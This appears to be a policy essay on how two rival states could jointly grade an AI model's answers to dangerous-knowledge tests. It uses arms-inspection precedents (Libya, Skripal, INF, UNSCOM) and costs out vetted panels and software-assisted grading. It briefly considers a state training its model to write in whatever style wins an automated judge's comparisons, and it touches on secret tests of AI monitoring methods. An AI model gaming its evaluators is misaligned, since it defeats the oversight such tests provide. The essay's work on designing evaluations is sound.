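Some knowledge is so dangerous that inspectors are not allowed to learn it. In December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The material it handed over included nuclear weapon designs obtained through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, sealed the documents, and they were flown to the United States in January 2004.

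The IAEA allowed only staff from nuclear-weapon states to examine the designs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, these are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty forbids them to help any other state acquire nuclear weapons, and the other members have promised not to seek or receive such help. An inspector from Sweden or Brazil who studied a working design could take home knowledge the treaty was meant to contain. The restriction excluded agency staff of most nationalities, including the Egyptian director general, Mohamed ElBaradei.

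An organisation with members from almost every country thus depended on a few specialists from five of them. Other members could question how the specialists had reached their conclusions, but could not repeat the work. They had some reason to accept this, because few governments wanted the designs to circulate. The owner of an AI model facing restrictions would be less willing to accept a judgement that a neutral party of its choosing could not check.

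If B's test included questions on nuclear weapon design, a similar rule would almost eliminate neutral graders. Suppose A and B are the United States and China. The other nuclear-weapon states under the treaty are Britain and France, which are American allies, and Russia, which is a close partner of China. The states could appoint one grader from each camp, but neither would be neutral, and together they would reproduce the division that the neutral member is supposed to resolve.

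Biology and computer security have no equivalent legal divide. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for all its members and does not reserve the underlying knowledge for a few. A state's secrecy laws or export controls could still prevent a foreign scientist from reading a hazardous protocol. The scientist might also need training in the secret part of the subject before grading answers about it. Training ten neutrals from ten countries would spread the knowledge further than a joint panel would, even if all ten were honest.

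The states could remove the most dangerous questions from the test, or replace them with harmless tasks that need similar skills. If they keep those questions, they could give the neutral party a narrower job. A Swiss official who is not allowed to read the protocols could still guard the keys, confirm that each grader locked in a mark before the discussion, and check that the computer calculated the average correctly. This would protect the procedure, but it would not resolve a split in which A's three graders say a method fails and B's three say it works. The states would therefore need a rule for ties, such as reporting an inconclusive result.

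One advantage of restricting access to people who already know the secrets is that they learn less from each document. An American weapons designer would have learned little about building a bomb from the Libyan papers. In an AI test, A and B could likewise prefer graders who had already worked on the most sensitive methods. These graders would also mark more accurately, but they are the experts each government is least willing to send abroad.

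### Protecting the result

An accurate finding can still lose its authority if one side reveals part of it. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. At Britain's request, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collected its own samples and sent them to laboratories it had approved for such work. On 12 April it announced that they had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW named the chemical only in a confidential report for member states, not in its public summary.

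Two days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicised what he said were confidential findings from the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical that Britain, the United States and other NATO countries had possessed. His account suggested that the OPCW had left out evidence pointing away from Russia. Spiez replied that only the OPCW could comment on the claim, but said it had no doubt that the British scientists had identified Novichok.

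On 18 April, the OPCW's director general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told its executive council that the laboratories had identified no other chemical in the samples from Salisbury. The substance Lavrov had cited, he said, came from a control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had added a chemical used to make BZ to that sample as a routine check on the quality of the analysis, and Lavrov had used its presence to attack the result publicly.

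The Spiez findings were also a target for intelligence services. On 13 April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The Dutch government made this public in October and said the officers had also planned to travel to Spiez.

Control answers could cause the same trouble in a grading room. Suppose one of B's graders misses the deliberate fault in a control protocol and gives it an 8. If that mark leaks, A can announce that B's expert rated a useless protocol as dangerous. A may claim the protocol was a real answer from its own model, and the panel could not correct the claim without breaking confidentiality.

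Before any marking starts, the expert who makes the controls could give both states a hash of a file that lists them, with random characters added so that nobody could guess the contents. If A later misrepresented a control, the panel could publish the file and anyone could check that it matched the hash. A match would prove that the panel had not invented its explanation afterwards, whereas the public had to rely largely on the OPCW's word about its control sample. Publishing the file would spoil those controls for future tests, but the states would need new ones anyway once the answers had leaked.

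The agreement should also say who may reply when a state publicly quotes the panel's findings. Spiez could not answer in detail while Lavrov quoted its findings, and the OPCW took four days to explain them. The panel would need a spokesperson who stays in office after the graders leave. A and B could also agree that a state which publishes part of the record loses the right to keep the related parts secret. This rule would need an exception for dangerous content, since A could otherwise leak one mark to force the release of B's reference answer.

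Publishing very little is another defence. If the only official result is whether the average reached 6, there are fewer details to quote out of context. But the public summary from Salisbury was also brief, and omitting the chemical's name left more room for competing accounts. Daley suggests that a cleared or jointly trusted panel could run sensitive tests of AI monitoring methods, keep the methods secret, and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. He warns that this would fail if the states did not trust how the panel described its results.

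A joint commission can handle disputes in private if both sides attend. Under the START treaties, American and Russian officials discussed complaints confidentially and decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that the two countries resolved their disputes over the first treaty through its commission and diplomatic channels. New START had a similar commission, but as of January 2023, Russia had not attended a session since October 2021. A grading agreement therefore needs a default result that takes effect if one side stops attending.

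### Counting objects and judging answers

Arms inspections differ most from grading in how much the inspectors have to understand. An INF inspector could generally check a missile only by looking at its exterior and measuring it, and didn't need to know how its guidance system worked. The treaty exempted any container too small to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. If a larger object was covered, the host had to show that it was something else, perhaps by removing part of the cover or letting the inspectors weigh it.

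A harder case arose at the factory gate, where a permitted missile could have a stage that looked like part of a banned one. The inspectors could image the closed canisters and have canisters opened up to eight times a year to measure the length and diameter of the stages. Both sides signed the measurements. If something remained unclear, the inspectors recorded the question, the host's explanation and any photographs in the report, and the host could add comments. When graders from two rival states give the same protocol a 4 and a 7, they have no comparable measurement that both can sign.

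UNSCOM's record in Iraq shows that inspection is much harder when inspectors have to judge instead of count. The UN panel that reviewed its work reported in Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999* that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. There was no comparable tally for biological weapons. Iraq could produce the agents with simple equipment that also had legitimate uses, and UNSCOM did not accept Iraq's declaration as a full account of its programme. The panel members differed over how much the remaining questions mattered. Their report repeated an earlier observation that some uncertainty is inevitable and that how much to accept is "a policy judgement".

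UNSCOM had called technical evaluation meetings to review the declaration, some at Iraq's request, and they supported UNSCOM's view. These reviews were closer to grading than measuring a missile is, because experts had to read a long document and decide whether it was good enough. But they were judging whether Iraq had told the whole truth about its past, and they could check its account against purchase records, equipment and the remains of destroyed weapons. Graders of AI test answers would have to predict whether a method would work, perhaps one that nobody has tried.

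To make that prediction, a grader has to follow the method closely enough to find its weakest step, and by then has learned it. An INF inspector could measure a missile stage correctly without learning how to build one. The specialists who examined Libya's designs had to understand them, and the IAEA limited the spread of that knowledge by choosing people from states that already had nuclear weapons. A and B could do the same for protocols that resemble known work, but if A's model produces a method that is new to both states, they can't choose a grader who already knows it.

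## What cleared grading costs in money, time and people

A grading panel would cost two major powers very little by the standards of arms control. Time is a tighter constraint than money, because seven scarce experts would go through months of vetting and then spend weeks in a locked room.

### Hours in the grading room

At 45 minutes per answer and six hours of grading a day, each grader needs 163.5 hours, or about 27 working days, to grade the 200 real answers and 18 control answers. At three hours per answer, each grader needs 109 working days, or about five months. If 30 answers are disputed and each takes half an hour to discuss, that adds two and a half days.

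Grading times vary widely between evaluations. Experts spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a piece of work in Patwardhan and colleagues' experiment, and at that rate the 218 answers would take 66 days. The median was only about five minutes in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared marking against a rubric with choosing the better of two answers. The research assistants who marked biology answers for Dev and colleagues also needed about five minutes per answer, but they were only checking whether it contained the listed points. A cleared grader has to decide whether a protocol would work, and might spend an hour in the offline library on a single enzyme.

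The states could save their own graders' time by dividing the answers among them. If A's three graders each marked a third of the real answers plus all the controls, and B's three did the same, all six would finish in about 11 days. The neutral grader would still need 27 days, since every answer needs a neutral mark. Each real answer would get three marks instead of seven.

### Pay and other costs

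Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert review costs $86, or $47.34 an hour. They base this on median wages and warn that experts this experienced probably cost more. A neutral grader's pay might be closer to that of a chemical weapons inspector. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement for a post starting in August 2026, lists estimated pay of $8,727 a month, or about $416 per working day. If the test covered AI engineering instead of biology, the graders might expect the $500,000 a year that some senior engineers earn.

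| | All answers, 45 minutes each | All answers, 3 hours each | 40 answers and 18 controls, 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days per grader | 27 | 109 | 7 |
| Hours for all seven graders | 1,145 | 4,578 | 305 |
| Pay at $47.34 an hour | $54,000 | $217,000 | $14,000 |
| Pay at an inspector's salary | $79,000 | $317,000 | $21,000 |
| Pay at $500,000 a year | $382,000 | $1.5 million | $102,000 |

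The last column shows an arrangement in which software grades most of the answers.

Pay is a small part of the total cost. The budget below uses the inspector's salary and 45 minutes per answer. The other prices are assumptions, chosen to show which costs grow with the number of answers.

| Item | What it depends on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' pay | Days of grading | $79,000 |
| Lodging and meals at $250 a night | Days of grading | $67,000 |
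| Guards and technicians at $3,000 a day | Days of grading | $82,000 |
| Translation at 20 cents a word | Number and length of answers | $22,000 |
| Flights at $2,000 each | Number of graders | $14,000 |
| Vetting at $10,000 a person | Number of people with access | $200,000 |
| Agreeing marks for the controls | Number of controls | $19,000 |
| Preparing a secure room | Paid once per site | $500,000 |
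| Total | | $983,000 |

About three quarters of this total is fixed and would be the same for 100 answers as for 200. Each extra answer costs about $1,150. If each answer takes three hours to grade, grading time quadruples, but the total rises by much less, to about $1.7 million. A second test in the same room with the same people would avoid most of the fixed costs.

The vetting cost covers 20 people: the seven graders, a second panel of seven for appeals, two translators and four technicians. Re-marking 20 answers on appeal would add only about $7,000 in pay, but the second panel has to be vetted before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

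Translators read the same secrets as the graders, so using them exposes the secrets to more people. One mistranslated quantity could also change a mark. The states could avoid both problems by choosing graders who share a language. The OPCW requires its inspectors to be fluent in English, but the same rule would exclude some good scientists from the panel.

Even $1.7 million is small compared with the budget of a standing inspectorate. The OPCW's member states approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). This pays for 210 inspections of the chemical industry and other work. The budget decision calls for "an adequate number" of inspectors but doesn't give a figure. It also puts €1.75 million into a special fund for cybersecurity, physical security and keeping the organisation running in an emergency. Protecting the grading room could therefore cost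 far more than the $500,000 assumed here, especially if the states build a new site.

Thirty-two OPCW members were behind on their contributions when they approved the budget. A fund with only two contributors would lose half its income if one stopped paying, which is another reason to collect the money before the test.

### Vetting the graders

In the United States, a government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and an investigator checks the answers and may interview the applicant and their contacts. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether the applicant is eligible. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

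A first Top Secret clearance for a defence contractor's employee takes an average of 243 days, according to the news site ClearanceJobs. The investigation takes 97 of those days and the adjudicator's decision takes 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

Government-wide figures are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that basis, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 148 days for high-risk posts, a category that includes Top Secret clearances, in the second quarter of the 2026 financial year, against a target of 75. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has found the official data on clearance times not reliable enough for oversight, so all these numbers warrant some caution.

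Around 80% of people being vetted can start work after a quick preliminary check, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. New graders could practise on the public sample questions while they wait, but should not see the secret ones until they are cleared.

People who already hold clearances are much quicker to appoint. Within the US Department of War, accepting an already vetted worker from another organisation takes about two days. But a biologist with a Top Secret clearance may well work for a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, which gives the rival state a reason to strike their name.

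The neutral grader has no such shortcut, because both states have to investigate them. If each investigation takes 243 days, the neutral grader waits eight months when the two run in parallel and sixteen when they run one after the other. Either state can also refuse clearance at the end. If each state would approve 70% of candidates, and the two decisions are independent, 49% would pass both. The states would then need to vet four candidates for a better than 90% chance of clearing at least one.

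The two states' decisions probably aren't independent, since a scientist with close ties to A will reassure A and worry B. In the worst case, only 40% of candidates pass both, so the states need five candidates, which may be everyone in the field who is qualified and willing.

### Keeping a panel on call

The states could avoid repeating this work by keeping a vetted panel between tests. The OPCW similarly stays ready for challenge inspections, which no state had yet requested, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In May 2025, 13 inspectors trained with live chemical agents in Slovakia. It also runs a situation centre that can support teams in the field around the clock. The OPCW uses the same people and skills for other missions, so the expense is not wasted.

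Seven full-time graders on an inspector's salary would cost about $733,000 a year. Two tests a year would occupy only 55 of their roughly 250 working days. They could spend some of the remaining days practising on old controls, but scientists who stop doing research gradually lose the knowledge that made them useful. A part-time panel would cost less and keep its members in their laboratories, but their employers would have to release them at short notice, perhaps for six weeks.

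Limits on how long people may serve make the shortage worse. The OPCW usually employs professional staff for no more than seven years, and says this makes it harder to keep the right mix of specialists. In November 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors, and it reports that this has noticeably helped. A and B could likewise let neutrals return after a break, though the same few people would then see more of both states' secrets with each new test.

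Visas can also cause delays. The convention requires member states to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years, but by May 2025 a quarter of those states had issued shorter ones or had not supplied the necessary information. A and B should issue each panel member's visa when they approve that person, not when a test begins.

### Letting software grade most of the answers

A hybrid arrangement would save the most time. Software that both states accept grades all 200 answers, and people grade only those it flags as uncertain, plus a random sample of the rest. If the software flags 20 answers and the states sample another 20, each grader has 58 to grade, including the controls, and finishes in about seven days. The total cost falls only to about $800,000, because the fixed costs remain. The graders read 20,000 words of A's answers instead of 100,000, but those words may be among the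 most sensitive, since the software would probably flag unfamiliar methods most often.

The arrangement assumes that the software can identify the answers it is likely to misgrade. One way to measure its confidence is to have it mark each answer several times and flag those whose marks vary. This misses any error that the software makes every time.

Such errors can be large. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven judge models marked up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. All seven gave lower marks than the assistants on average, by between 6 and 48 points. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed best with the assistants about which projects were better, with a correlation of 0.74, but its marks were 41 points too low on average. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because they had no report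 on whether the students' code ran. But a judge that marked A's protocols as harshly as Claude Opus 5.5 marked these projects would lower the average by about four points, even if it were completely consistent.

The random audit is meant to catch this. Cleared graders mark 20 of the 180 answers on which the software was confident, and the states compare the two sets of marks. A gap of four points would be obvious. The audit would have an 89% chance of including at least one badly misjudged answer if the software had made 18 such errors among the 180, but only a 38% chance if it had made four.

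Graders must mark each answer before they see the software's mark. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, people who had already graded an answer themselves rated 96% of the software's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.54. Asking graders whether a mark looks reasonable is therefore a much weaker test than asking them to give their own mark.

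The states should also choose the audit sample after the software has locked its marks. Otherwise, anyone who knows the sample could arrange for those 20 answers to be graded well. Each state could commit to a secret random number by publishing its hash. The two could then reveal their numbers and combine them to select the answers, so that neither could steer the choice alone.

A small audit can't settle a close result. If the difference between the software's mark and the panel's typically varies by 1.5 points from answer to answer, 20 audited answers measure the average difference with an uncertainty of 1.5/√20, or about 0.34 points. Because the correction applies to 180 of the 200 answers, the uncertainty in the overall average is about 0.3 points. The states could accept a corrected average below 5.4 or above 6.6, about two uncertainties from the threshold of 6. For anything in between,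 the panel would have to grade another 160 answers, which would take 20 more days. Grading would usually take the full 27 days for a model that deserves 5.8, but not for one that deserves 3.

Software may be better at comparing answers than at scoring them. In *JudgmentBench*, the average rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and the human graders was 0.2 when both used rubrics and 0.375 when both compared answers. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.242 and 0.611. The software judge could therefore compare each protocol with several agreed examples worth, say, 4, 6 and 8 points. The results would still need an audit, because A could train its model to write in whatever style wins these comparisons.

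### Keeping up with new models

Researchers move to new models quickly. In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By November 2026, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* was using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. If A and B began vetting graders when a model came out, eight months could pass before anyone read an answer. Even if a panel were ready, grading would take five months at three hours an answer, and by then A could be about to replace the model.

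Testing before release leaves even less time. Full human grading would take 27 working days, or more than five weeks, which is too long for a 30-day window like the one in the American executive order. The hybrid's seven days would fit. The states would also need time to run the test, discuss disputed answers and hear appeals, as well as for the legal agreements and code review that slowed the double-blind test of Google's model.

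A and B could therefore settle the rubric, the room and the panel in advance, then test only major new models. They would need a rule for what counts as major, because A could otherwise release a series of small updates that together amount to a new model. More frequent tests would cover those updates but take more of the neutral grader's time. Each state can add its own graders as the work grows, but both have to accept any additional neutral grader.
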